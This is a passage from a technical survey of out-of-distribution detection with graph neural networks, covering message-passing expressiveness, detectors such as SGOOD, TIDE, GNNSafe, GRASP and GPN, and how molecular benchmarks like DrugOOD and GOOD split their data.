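The table is the same for decalin and bicyclopentyl. Carbons of the same type start with the same vector and have the same types of neighbour, so they receive the same updates in every round, whatever the learned weights. The two molecules therefore have identical embeddings under any pooling. With decalin as the ID input and bicyclopentyl as the OOD input, a detector that scores these embeddings would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all the scores would tie.

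Only some extra input features distinguish the two molecules. A flag that marks atoms in rings doesn't help, because every carbon in both molecules is in a ring. Ring size does help, and so does a flag that marks bonds in rings, because the bond between the two A carbons belongs to a ring only in decalin. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) uses edge betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths between pairs of atoms run through a bond. The bond that joins the rings in bicyclopentyl lies on the shortest paths for 25 of the 45 pairs, compared with about 13 for the shared bond in decalin, if tied paths count as fractions.

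*Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that counting closed walks, which return to the atom where they started, also distinguishes bicyclopentyl from decalin. Bicyclopentyl has 20 such walks of length five, ten around each ring, and decalin has none. Some graph transformers receive a related feature, the probability that a random walk of a given length returns to its starting node.

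Message passing gives some different graphs identical representations, but these exact ties are probably a minor part of the detection problem. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), message passing can't determine a graph's diameter, the length of its shortest cycle or its total number of cycles. But the 1-WL test, which marks the limit of message passing's ability to tell graphs apart, distinguishes any two different trees and almost all random graphs. Different elements and bond types also break many ties in real molecules.

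More expressive networks aren't necessarily better calibrated. Trivedi and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into graphs and rotated the images to create a distribution shift. At 40 degrees, the calibration error was 0.245 for a message-passing network and 0.273 for a graph transformer.

### Patterns that the labels don't require

A network may not learn to represent a difference even when it is able to. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of graph. Graphs in both classes contain a six-node cycle, but only those in one class contain a triangle. A classifier can get every label right by detecting triangles, so training with cross-entropy does little to make it encode the six-node cycle. If an out-of-distribution graph has some other structure in place of that cycle, the network may give it the same embedding as an in-distribution graph.

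Ding and colleagues measured how common such differences are by splitting graphs into densely connected groups of nodes, without using the class labels. In four of six datasets, more than 44% of the OOD graphs contained a group that never appeared in the ID graphs. This suggests a usable signal, but the figure needs a baseline because new ID graphs can also contain groups absent from the training set. A detector would have to tell the two cases apart.

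Their detector, SGOOD, builds these groups into the embedding in four steps.

1. A community-detection algorithm divides the graph into connected, non-overlapping groups. It looks for high modularity, meaning more edges inside groups than chance would produce.
2. A GNN runs on the original graph, and pooling combines the node vectors within each group.
3. Each group becomes one node of a smaller "super graph", with an edge wherever an original edge linked two groups. A second GNN runs on the super graph.
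4. The detector joins the pooled vectors from both levels, scales the result to unit length and computes a Mahalanobis distance.

Training also includes a contrastive stage, which creates altered versions of each graph by dropping, sampling or swapping whole groups. Altering single nodes or edges might destroy the very structures that the network should learn. (The printed formula takes the largest distance to any class mean, where the standard score takes the smallest. This is probably a slip.)

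Ding and colleagues prove that SGOOD can distinguish some graphs that message passing can't, provided the pooling functions lose no information. Decalin and bicyclopentyl should be such a pair. Bicyclopentyl splits best into its two rings, which are joined by one bond. Decalin has no equivalent split, because any cut through it breaks at least two bonds.

| Dataset with withheld classes | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | SGOOD | Best other method |
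|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 0.613 | 0.547 | 0.674 | 0.744 | 0.732 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.428 | 0.245 | 0.693 | 0.788 | 0.708 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.581 | 0.496 | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 0.506 | 0.551 | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.727 |

SGOOD has the highest AUROC on all four datasets, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance already gives most of the improvement over softmax confidence and energy. SGOOD's AUROC is between 0.02 and 0.10 higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance. Its margin over the best of the eleven competing methods is large only on IMDB-MULTI. On ENZYMES and IMDB-BINARY, the margin is about 0.01, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

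### Separating features from connections

In node-level detection, a network that relies on only one part of its input can miss changes in the rest. Suppose a paper's text is enough to predict its topic in a citation network. If the citations change but the text doesn't, a classifier that relies on the text will still produce high-confidence predictions, so its scores won't reflect the change.

Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, try to prevent this with a method called TIDE. It trains three networks together. The first uses both features and edges, the second only the features, and the third only the edges, with every node feature set to 1. Penalties discourage the three from encoding the same information, so that cues available from features alone or edges alone end up in the second and third networks. At test time TIDE discards those two, computes energies from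 the first, and averages them over neighbours.

Each network also has an information-bottleneck objective. For the joint network, with features X, edges A, embedding Z and labels Y, it is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X,A;Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The objective rewards information about the label and penalizes any other information the embedding retains.

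SGOOD keeps structure that the labels don't require, whereas TIDE compresses it away. TIDE is based on the assumption that compression will make the model classify familiar nodes so confidently that unfamiliar ones stand out.

The theoretical case for this is weak. According to the proof, label-irrelevant information tends to zero in the embeddings of ID nodes and is at least as large in those of OOD nodes. But mutual information is never negative, so once the first part holds, the second is true of any network. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a gap between the two groups or rule out a confident mistake like the one on propane.

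The experiments are more persuasive. This table shows the AUROC as Wang, Qiu and Huang added parts of the method to GNNSafe, the neighbour-averaging energy detector:

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (GNNSafe) | 0.912 | 0.849 | 0.938 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| With the bottleneck | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.735 | 0.722 |
| With a penalty on leftover dependence between features and edges | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.969 | 0.876 | 0.727 |
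| Full TIDE | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.974 | 0.897 | 0.727 |

On four of the five datasets, the bottleneck alone accounts for most of the gain, and separating features from edges adds little. The exception is Twitch, where the penalty on leftover dependence adds 0.14. The bottleneck also helps without neighbour averaging, raising the AUROC of plain energy from 0.831 to 0.869 on Cora and from 0.512 to 0.706 on Twitch. TIDE didn't always beat DeGEM, which fits an energy to node embeddings. On Cora, TIDE did better when the edges changed (0.952 against 0.920) and slightly worse when the features changed (0.979 against 0.987).

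### Eight detectors on controlled shifts

Ordinary benchmarks rarely show which change a detector has responded to, because features, connections and classes tend to change together. Cai and colleagues therefore generated graphs in which they could change one thing at a time. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes, with 16 features per node and an average of 12 neighbours. The features of node i are

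$$x_i = 3e_{c_i} + r_i v + \epsilon_i$$

The first term is a prototype of length 3 for the node's class. The second adds or subtracts one unit in a fixed direction v, depending on whether the node's hidden role $r_i$ is +1 or −1. The last is Gaussian noise, with a variance of 4 in one direction that is irrelevant to the class and 1 in every other direction. The graph has three versions, in which an average of 2, 4 or 8 of a node's 12 neighbours share its class. Cai and colleagues call these heterophilic, neutral and homophilic.

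In the main tests, a random half of the test nodes count as OOD, and the generator changes them in one of four ways.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The high-variance noise direction rotates by 45 degrees | Edges, the length of each feature vector, the class probabilities given the features |
| Structural | Edges that touch OOD nodes tend to link nodes with the same hidden role | Features, number of neighbours, number of edges between each pair of classes |
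| Combined | Both of the above | – |
| Unseen classes | Each class prototype rotates by 60 degrees towards a new direction | Edges, noise |

Softmax confidence, energy and GNNSafe shared one trained classifier, while TIDE, DeGEM, NODESAFE, GPN and GOLD each had their own network. NODESAFE penalises variation in the sum of the logits, GPN fits a density to each class and spreads the evidence through the graph, and GOLD generates artificial outlier embeddings during training. Each detector ran on ten independently generated datasets per setting.

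Under the feature, structural and combined shifts, every mean AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.515, and FPR95 was about 0.94 to 0.96. With unseen classes, AUROCs ranged from 0.451 to 0.636, and FPR95 was still at least 0.87.

Cai and colleagues compared these results with a simple density model of the raw features, which uses one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance. It works much like a Mahalanobis score without a neural network. With unseen classes, it reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on all three types of graph. On the neutral graphs it scored 0.795, against 0.611 for GPN, so the raw features contained information that the detectors didn't use.

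Neighbour averaging can explain much of this loss. The new prototypes are 3 units from the old ones, which is three standard deviations of the noise. An ideal test given the displacement and the node's original class would have an AUROC of about 0.98. A network might first average each node's features with those of 12 neighbours, roughly as a graph convolutional network does. Because the OOD nodes are scattered at random, ID and OOD nodes have the same share of OOD neighbours on average, so only a node's own features, with a weight of 1/13, separate the groups. Averaging shrinks the displacement to 3/13 but the noise only to 1/√13. This leaves the groups 0.83 standard deviations apart, and even the ideal test reaches an AUROC of only about 0.72. Differences between neighbourhoods add further noise, and a second round of averaging can add more.

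The same averaging helps classification on the homophilic graphs, because most of a node's neighbours share its class and reinforce the signal. But scores from an accurate classifier can still detect unseen classes poorly. On those graphs, the shared classifier classified 98.4% of the ID nodes correctly, while the AUROC for unseen classes was 0.610 with softmax confidence and 0.608 with energy.

### What constrained shifts can establish

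Because the generator holds so much fixed, a near-chance result helps identify what a detector fails to use. Under the structural shift, the detectors had access to the edges but responded weakly to a new relation between features and edges. TIDE and DeGEM achieve high AUROCs when researchers alter edges in other ways, but those alterations can also change how often classes connect, which the survey's generator keeps constant. The survey used variants of the released code for TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD, so some of the difference in results could come from implementation or tuning.

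Near-chance results are also weaker evidence against a detector when the shift is hard to detect. In the two directions affected by the feature shift, the noise variances are 4 and 1 for ID nodes. For OOD nodes, both variances are 2.5, with a correlation of 0.6. The likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score when both distributions are known, has an AUROC of 0.73. Detectors that have never encountered the shift can't be expected to reach that, though 0.50 is still well below it. The shift also leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so responding to it would not improve a good classifier's predictions.

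In the structural test, rewiring affects every edge that touches an OOD node. Half of all nodes are OOD, so about half of an ID node's edges are also subject to rewiring. A detector that picked up the change could reasonably flag many ID nodes, and the benchmark would count those flags as errors. Even a simple measure of how well each node's features match its neighbours' stayed near chance.

With unseen classes, the experiment favours the simple density because the generator draws features from Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance, as the density assumes. It also places the OOD nodes at random, which puts networks that average over neighbours at a disadvantage. Papers on a new topic often cite each other, so averaging over them could strengthen the signal instead of diluting it. The gap between 0.80 and 0.64 is therefore good evidence that a learned detector can lose information, but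 a poor estimate of how much it loses on a real network. The experiment also doesn't test pooling, because it only scores single nodes.

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) ran comparable tests on whole graphs. They created unusual synthetic graphs by adding new small structures or changing the mix of existing ones, while keeping the distribution of graph sizes fixed. They also edited NCI1 molecules, moving rings or replacing six-membered rings with smaller rings and short chains. The main edits preserved each molecule's atoms and number of bonds, so a detector could not identify the edited molecules by their size.

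Most of the 12 detectors from the graph-level benchmark tested this way missed many of the changes. A Mahalanobis distance on counts of small connected subgraphs, with a shrinkage covariance, detected them. The 12 detectors learn from normal graphs without distinguishing classes, so dropping the classification task doesn't by itself preserve the missing structure. Subgraph counts have an advantage here, as the Gaussian density did, because the edits change exactly what they count. But they need no neural-network training, so it takes little extra work to run them alongside a learned detector and check for changes that its embedding may have lost.

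## Scoring nodes inside a connected graph

Message passing mixes the features of neighbouring ID and OOD nodes before the detector scores them, so the detector can't score each node independently, the way it can score photographs. With two rounds of message passing, adding one unfamiliar account to a payment network can change the score of every account within two edges of it. Errors therefore tend to occur in clusters, and a node's score can change after the detector has accepted the node as ID.

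Mixing information between linked nodes can also help detection. If unfamiliar nodes link mostly to each other, a node's neighbours provide extra evidence about it, which a detector can be designed to use.

### Averaging energies over neighbours

GNNSafe, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by score propagation. It takes the energies from an ordinary trained classifier and replaces each one with a weighted average of the node's own energy and its neighbours':

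$$E_i^{\text{new}} = w E_i + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_j$$

Here N(i) is the set of node i's neighbours and $d_i$ is their number. The defaults are w = 0.5 and two steps, and nothing needs retraining. The classifier also has two rounds of message passing, so a final score can depend on nodes up to four edges away.

Suppose an OOD node has an energy of −2 and three familiar neighbours with energies of −8, −7 and −7, which average −7.33. One step moves the node's energy to −4.67, making the node look more familiar. The table adds three other cases.

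| Node | Energy | Neighbours' average | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD node among OOD nodes | −5 | −2 | −3.50 |
| ID node among ID nodes | −3 | −7.33 | −5.17 |
| OOD node among ID nodes | −2 | −7.33 | −4.67 |
| ID node among OOD nodes | −6 | −2 | −4.00 |

In the top two rows, the classifier's energies wrongly rank the ID node as less familiar than the OOD node, and propagation corrects the order. In the bottom two rows, the original order is correct, but propagation reverses it.

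Wu and colleagues prove that each propagation step moves a node's energy towards its neighbours' average. But any weighted average of a node's energy with its neighbours' does this, whether or not the neighbours' energies are informative, so the evidence for using propagation comes from experiments.

### Results on Twitch, Amazon and Cora

In the Twitch test, the ID nodes are users in the German region, and the OOD nodes are users in the Spanish, French and Russian regions. Propagation raised the energy score's average AUROC from 0.512 to 0.668. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.336.

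Wu and colleagues also tried outlier exposure, using Twitch users from a further region as examples of OOD nodes. An added loss penalises ID nodes whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, higher limit. The two techniques work well together:

| AUROC on Twitch | Without propagation | With propagation |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier examples | 0.512 | 0.668 |
| Outlier examples in training | 0.845 | 0.954 |

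Outlier exposure contributed more than propagation, but the outliers were of the same kind as the test data. The 0.954 doesn't show how well the method would work if the outliers were less similar to the data the detector is later used on.

Twitch is also an ideal case for propagation, because the regions are separate graphs, so no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node. Even so, propagation raised AUROC from 0.577 to 0.879 on the Russian region but only from 0.388 to 0.491 on the Spanish one.

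Some of the figures for competing methods are doubtful. The summary table gives Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.557, but that is its result for the Russian region alone, and its average across the three regions is 0.472. The table gives ODIN 0.582, but its regional results average 0.674, slightly above GNNSafe. If the regional figures are right, GNNSafe loses its advantage over older methods on Twitch when no outlier examples are used.

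Standard scores sometimes work well on nodes. On Amazon's network of products bought together, softmax confidence reached AUROCs of 0.940 to 0.983 in three tests, which left little room for propagation to improve detection. GNNSafe, which uses propagation, reached 0.974 to 0.996. Mahalanobis distance did much worse, at 0.717 to 0.765.

On Cora, propagation raised the energy score's AUROC by 0.158 when the OOD nodes had random edges, by 0.073 when they had altered features, and by 0.014 when they came from withheld topics. In the first two tests, the OOD nodes form a separate graph, as on Twitch. In the third, they are in the same citation network as the in-distribution papers, so averaging over neighbors mixes the two groups' scores.

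Later detectors, including NODESAFE and TIDE, kept GNNSafe's propagation step and changed the training. Researchers have since found graphs where propagation makes detection worse.

### When averaging helps

Suppose a share q of each node's neighbours are the same type as the node, ID or OOD. With w = 0.5, one step multiplies the difference between the average OOD energy and the average ID energy by q, so propagation never widens this difference. Propagation also averages out the noise in individual energies, and it improves the ranking only if the noise shrinks faster than the difference.

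The table assumes four neighbours per node, independent Gaussian noise, and an initial difference of one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

| Share of neighbours on the node's own side | AUROC after one step |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.73 |
| 25% | 0.62 |

The break-even point is about 57%. In practice the gains are probably smaller, because message passing has already made neighbouring energies similar, so their errors are less likely to cancel.

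Propagation also improves detection only if ID nodes have lower energy than OOD nodes on average. If they have higher energy, reducing the noise makes the reversed ranking more consistent. For example, if every node's neighbours shared its ID or OOD status, one propagation step would lower an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.41.

When OOD nodes are scattered at random, ID and OOD nodes have the same mix of neighbours on average. The neighbours' half of the formula then adds noise without helping to separate the two groups, so propagation tends to make the ranking worse.

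Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a formal condition. In their model, an edge joins two nodes on the same side with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$ and two nodes on opposite sides with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. Take N test nodes from each side, with scores that already rank the two groups correctly on average. Propagation is then likely to preserve or widen the difference between the group averages if

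$$\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}} > \frac{1}{N}$$

After multiplying by N, this means that, among these test nodes, a node should have on average at least one more neighbour on its own side than on the other.

The theorem adds up the neighbours' scores, whereas GNNSafe averages them. Adding up ten similar scores can make the difference between the two groups ten times as large without changing the AUROC, because the spread within each group may grow just as much. The theorem explains why links within each group matter, but it doesn't guarantee better detection.

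The experiments support the main idea. Ma and colleagues withheld some classes and applied propagation to the softmax confidence of a graph convolutional network. The last column gives the results for their own method, GRASP.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | With plain propagation | With GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.935 |
| Amazon | 0.893 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| Coauthor | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
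| Chameleon | 0.580 | 0.504 | 0.769 |
| Squirrel | 0.485 | 0.362 | 0.611 |

Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages tend to differ in class. Plain propagation lowered the AUROC on both. On Squirrel, the ranking was already slightly reversed, and propagation made it clearly worse.

### Class homophily and ID–OOD mixing

How well propagation works depends on whether edges join ID nodes to OOD nodes, not on whether they join nodes of the same class. Suppose classes A and B are ID, and C and D are OOD. If A nodes link only to B nodes and C nodes only to D nodes, no linked nodes share a class, so homophily is zero. Propagation would still work well because no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node. If A nodes link only to C nodes and B nodes only to D nodes, homophily is also zero, but every edge joins an ID node to an OOD node.

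When the OOD nodes come from withheld classes, strong homophily ensures that few edges connect them to in-distribution nodes, since two nodes of the same class are always both in-distribution or both OOD. Under heterophily, there could be few or many such edges. If the OOD nodes differ in something other than class, such as year of publication, class homophily doesn't determine how many edges connect the two groups.

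Homophily doesn't ensure success either. On Reddit2, a large homophilic network, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.441 for energy and 0.320 for GNNSafe. This is what one would expect from propagating scores that start out reversed. (*Credal Graph Neural Networks* gives 0.620 for GNNSafe on Reddit2. The two papers' figures for GNNSafe agree exactly on four other datasets, so one of these may be a misprint.)

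### Adding edges between training nodes

GRASP changes the graph before it propagates the scores, and leaves the classifier as it is. It has four steps.

1. Take the test nodes with the highest and lowest softmax confidence, 5% at each end, as provisional ID and OOD sets.
2. For each labelled training node, divide its number of edges to the provisional ID set by one plus its number of edges to the provisional OOD set.
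3. Select the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios, and link all of them to each other.
4. Propagate the scores for eight steps along the new graph.

The method adds edges only between training nodes because these are certain to be ID. Ma and colleagues also tried linking the provisional test sets directly, which reinforced any mistakes in them. With those edges, the average AUROC over the five datasets in the table above was 0.659, compared with 0.852 for GRASP.

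They prove that the added edges widen the gap between ID and OOD nodes if the selected training nodes have more links to ID test nodes than to OOD ones. The improvement seems to come from the number of these links. In the two-step version that the proof covers, the new edges make a test node look more familiar in proportion to its number of links to the selected training nodes, regardless of its own score.

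GRASP may therefore owe much of its success to measuring how well a node connects to the training data. On Reddit2, softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.466 and GRASP reached 0.985, which would be hard to explain if the original scores supplied most of the signal. Linking a random half of the training nodes gave an average AUROC of 0.812 on the five smaller datasets, compared with 0.734 for plain propagation. That is about two thirds of GRASP's gain. A score that ignores the classifier and measures only closeness to the training nodes would be a useful baseline.

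Closeness to training nodes helps identify unfamiliar nodes in these benchmarks partly because the labelled nodes are spread across the familiar classes. If a company labelled accounts in only one part of its network, ordinary accounts elsewhere might look unfamiliar.

OOD nodes that link to ID nodes also remain difficult to detect. On Cora, Ma and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.9% on these nodes with softmax confidence and 50.5% with GRASP. For OOD nodes linked to other OOD nodes, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 78.4%. On a large patent network, GRASP detected only 9.9% of the OOD nodes linked to ID nodes. Reddit2 was an exception, where accuracy on such nodes rose from 54.9% to 93.6%.

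### Limiting extreme energies

Propagation can also spread a single extreme energy to many nodes. Suppose an OOD node with energy −2 has three OOD neighbours at −2 and one ID neighbour at −30. The neighbours' average is −9, so one step lowers the node's energy to −5.5. If the ID neighbour were at −8, the node's energy would fall only to −2.75.

NODESAFE, by Yang and colleagues, adds two penalties to GNNSafe's training. One discourages variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector, and the other discourages variation in the sum of the logits, which classification training does not constrain. Without outlier examples, the penalties raised AUROC on Twitch from 0.668 to 0.900. With outlier examples, AUROC rose from 0.954 to 0.985, and FPR95 fell from 0.336 to 0.034. The AUROC gain on Arxiv, where the OOD nodes are newer papers, was much smaller, from 0.711 to 0.724.

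The theory behind the length penalty uses an incorrect lower bound on the energy. For C classes and logit vectors of length M, the claimed bound is $-\ln C - M/\sqrt{C}$. With two classes and a length of 10, this is −7.76, but the logits (10, 0) have an energy of −10.00. A correct bound is $-\ln C - M$, so fixing the length still bounds the energy, but less tightly than claimed.

Most of the benefit came from the length penalty. Used alone, it gave an AUROC of 0.862 on Twitch, while the sum penalty alone gave 0.654, slightly worse than GNNSafe. On Cora, the sum penalty alone cut the average AUROC from 0.913 to 0.693.

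The large gain on Twitch is surprising because the dataset has only two classes. The sum and length of two logits determine both values, except for which class gets the larger one, so if both penalties worked perfectly, every familiar node would have the same energy. Detection would then depend entirely on unfamiliar nodes having higher energy. The penalties don't control this when training includes no outliers, so NODESAFE's theory doesn't fully explain its success there.

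### Averaging only over similar neighbours

Another option is to limit the influence of dissimilar neighbours. *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with EPGNN, a method that gives neighbour j a weight proportional to $e^{1-|E_i-E_j|}$ and includes the node itself in the average.

With these weights, the OOD node at −2 whose neighbours are at −8, −7 and −7 moves only to −2.08, whereas GNNSafe moved it to −4.67, so its familiar neighbours no longer mask it. But an ID node with a misleading energy of −3 and the same neighbours moves only to −3.17. Propagation is useful because it corrects isolated errors like this one, and the weights can't distinguish such an error from an OOD node with familiar neighbours.

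This may be why selective propagation adds little in the experiments. In tests with withheld classes on three networks, it raised the average AUROC by 1.13 percentage points. A separate training term, which aligns a node's energy with the entropy of its class probabilities, had already added 9.05 points. Training stops when the sum of AUROC and accuracy no longer improves, which requires a validation set with labelled OOD nodes that many users won't have.

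### Spreading evidence through the graph

Graph Posterior Network (GPN), which Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, in *Graph Posterior Network*, introduced in 2021, propagates estimates of evidence in place of energies.

1. A small network turns each node's own features into an embedding, without using any edges.
2. For each class, a normalising flow estimates how densely the embeddings of that class fill the region around the node. The density, multiplied by a constant, becomes a pseudo-count, as if the model had seen that many similar examples of the class.
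3. Personalised PageRank averages the pseudo-counts over the graph. Its weights are the shares of time that a random walk spends at each node if it keeps restarting from the node of interest.
4. The model adds one to each class's count. The proportions give the class probabilities, and the total measures how much evidence there is.

A node far from the training data and without neighbours gets pseudo-counts near zero, so its total evidence is low and its class probabilities are nearly equal. A softmax classifier could give the same node a very confident prediction.

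Stadler and colleagues designed GPN to satisfy three axioms. First, without neighbours, a node with more unusual features should get higher uncertainty. Second, a node with strong evidence should make its neighbours more certain. Third, neighbours that point to different classes should make a node's label more uncertain. They prove that GPN satisfies all three for homophilic graphs.

The second axiom leads to the same weakness as score propagation. Suppose an unfamiliar node has no evidence of its own, and every other node the walk reaches has a total pseudo-count of 27. If the walk spends 30% of its time at the unfamiliar node, that node receives a pseudo-count of 18.9 (70% of 27) from the others and no longer looks unusual.

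GPN outperformed the alternatives in the paper that introduced it, but later comparisons are mixed. Wu and colleagues withheld topics on Cora and measured an AUROC of 0.903 for GPN and 0.914 for plain energy. When they gave the OOD nodes of a co-author network random edges, GPN reached 0.347 and energy 0.962. This may be because GPN computes its pseudo-counts from features alone, so random edges change which nodes it averages over without lowering the average evidence. On Chameleon, however, Ma and colleagues found that GPN scored 0.682, second only to GRASP.

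### Which uncertainty marks an unfamiliar node?

A model that counts evidence for each class can be uncertain because it has too little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures the first as vacuity and the second as dissonance. Vacuity is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. Dissonance is high when several classes have similar amounts of evidence.

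The table compares them with entropy and with knowledge uncertainty, the measure of disagreement between predictions.

| Node | Evidence for three classes | Entropy | Vacuity | Dissonance | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Conflicting | 9, 9, 9 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| No evidence | 0, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 |

The last two nodes have the same entropy, although only the last one looks unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues report that vacuity detected OOD nodes best on six real networks, while dissonance was best at detecting misclassified nodes.

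They also argue that knowledge uncertainty can't separate the last two nodes, because it is low for both. For a detector, though, only the ranking matters, and 0.27 is well above 0.03. In this idealised case knowledge uncertainty works too. GPN's measure, the total evidence, ranks nodes exactly as vacuity does when the number of classes is fixed. (Stadler and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, a term that Zhao and colleagues reserve for knowledge uncertainty, so the two papers disagree less than their wording suggests.)

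Estimating the evidence is harder. GKDE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, estimates it from distance in the graph. Each labelled node contributes evidence for its class to other nodes, and the contribution shrinks as the shortest path between them gets longer. With a bandwidth of one edge, a labelled node two edges away contributes 22% as much as an adjacent one. The network then learns to reproduce these estimates. Like GRASP, GKDE therefore treats nodes far from the labelled ones as unfamiliar. Its results vary widely. When topics were withheld on Cora, its AUROC was 0.572 in the experiments of Wu and colleagues and 0.863 in those of Ma and colleagues, who withheld different topics.

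*Credal Graph Neural Networks*, from December 2025, introduced a model that outputs a range of probabilities for each class. Data uncertainty is the lowest entropy of any prediction within these ranges, and knowledge uncertainty is the highest entropy minus the lowest. If a two-class model gives class A a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy ranges from 0.33 to 0.69, so knowledge uncertainty is 0.37. If the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, knowledge uncertainty is only 0.005, and nearly all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. The main version of the model combines the raw features with the embeddings from every layer, so later rounds of message passing can't erase information from earlier layers.

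The table gives the AUROC of both kinds of uncertainty for this model and for an ordinary ensemble. The first four graphs are heterophilic.

| Dataset | Ensemble: data | Ensemble: knowledge | Credal: data | Credal: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.740 | 0.302 | 0.724 | 0.777 |
| Squirrel | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.739 | 0.770 |
| ArXiv | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Patents | 0.482 | 0.604 | 0.708 | 0.601 |
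| Coauthor | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Reddit2 | 0.588 | 0.721 | 0.664 | 0.673 |

The paper concludes that the better kind of uncertainty depends on the dataset, but in its results it also depends on the model. On ArXiv and Patents, the two large heterophilic graphs, data uncertainty works better for the credal model and knowledge uncertainty works better for the ensemble. The ensemble results therefore don't fit the paper's suggestion that data uncertainty may become more useful as graphs get larger. Choosing the better kind for a new graph would require labelled OOD nodes, and the wrong choice can make detection much worse, as the ensemble's score of 0.302 on Chameleon shows.

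The credal model has the highest AUROC on all four heterophilic graphs in the paper's main comparison, but that comparison doesn't include GRASP. The GNNSafe figures for these graphs match those of Ma and colleagues, so the two papers probably used the same tests. If so, GRASP did better on ArXiv (0.812) and Patents (0.721), while the credal model did better on Squirrel and very slightly better on Chameleon.

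### Familiar nodes in unfamiliar positions

Most of these tests withhold classes or alter features, but a node can also be unusual only in its position in the network. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) splits nodes by popularity (how central a node is), locality (how close it is to a chosen part of the graph), and density (how often its neighbours link to each other). The density-based shift was very hard to detect. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping* (Bao, Wu and colleagues) also splits ID and OOD nodes by topology to make tests more demanding.

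Message passing can miss density for the same reason that it can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. If every node has the same features, it gives the same vector to all the nodes in a ring of six and in two separate triangles, even though a node's two neighbours are linked to each other in the triangles but not in the ring. Propagating the scores can't recover this difference, because averaging identical scores leaves them identical. Real nodes have varied features, which may partly indicate density, but counting the triangles around each node would measure it directly.

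## How the scores behave under molecular size, scaffold and assay shifts

In a large network, a node's neighbours can correct or mask its score. Each molecule is a separate graph, so a detector can use only the molecule itself. Detection results depend on the scoring function, the encoder and how the benchmark separates familiar molecules from unfamiliar ones.

### How DrugOOD and GOOD split molecules

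DrugOOD takes its molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-discovery experiments. Ji and colleagues group the molecules into domains and sort the domains. About 60% of the molecules go to the training side, the next 20% form an OOD validation set, and the last 20% form the OOD test set. Part of the training side becomes the ID test set.

In the size split, each domain contains all the molecules with a given number of atoms. The largest molecules go into training, so the OOD molecules are smaller. GOOD's HIV split, described earlier, also trains on the larger molecules, those with 17 or more atoms, not counting hydrogens. The HIV drug zidovudine (19 atoms) falls in the training range, while caffeine (14) and aspirin (13) are OOD. GOOD's other molecular datasets, PCBA and ZINC, also have size splits, which probably train on the larger molecules too. In GOOD's synthetic-graph and sentence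 datasets, the largest graphs are OOD instead.

Smaller molecules can fit fewer rings and functional groups and have fewer points of contact with a protein. On DrugOOD's IC50 data, where the label depends on how much of a compound it takes to halve a target's activity, the predictor's AUC fell from 92.35 to 67.48 on smaller molecules, a larger drop than for new scaffolds or assays.

The scaffold split does not cleanly isolate the effect of new scaffolds. Ji and colleagues sort the scaffolds by molecular size, so the OOD scaffolds also tend to belong to smaller molecules. Many ID test molecules have new scaffolds too. In the core version of the IC50 data, the ID test set covers 24,112 scaffolds and the training set only 6,881, so at least 17,231 scaffolds in the ID test set are absent from training. These account for at least 56% of the ID test molecules, probably because many scaffolds occur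 in only one molecule, which can't be in both sets.

A perfect detector of new scaffolds would flag every OOD molecule in this split, but also at least 56% of the ID molecules. If it gave only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC would be at most 0.72. A detector with a higher AUROC must be using other information, such as size.

The assay split puts the largest assays in training and the smallest in the OOD test set. In the core IC50 data, the 311 training assays average about 110 molecules each, and the 699 OOD test assays about 27. The molecules in the two sets need not differ chemically. The experiment and often the target protein change, while the share of active molecules stays similar. GOOD has no assay split.

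### Six scores on two frozen encoders

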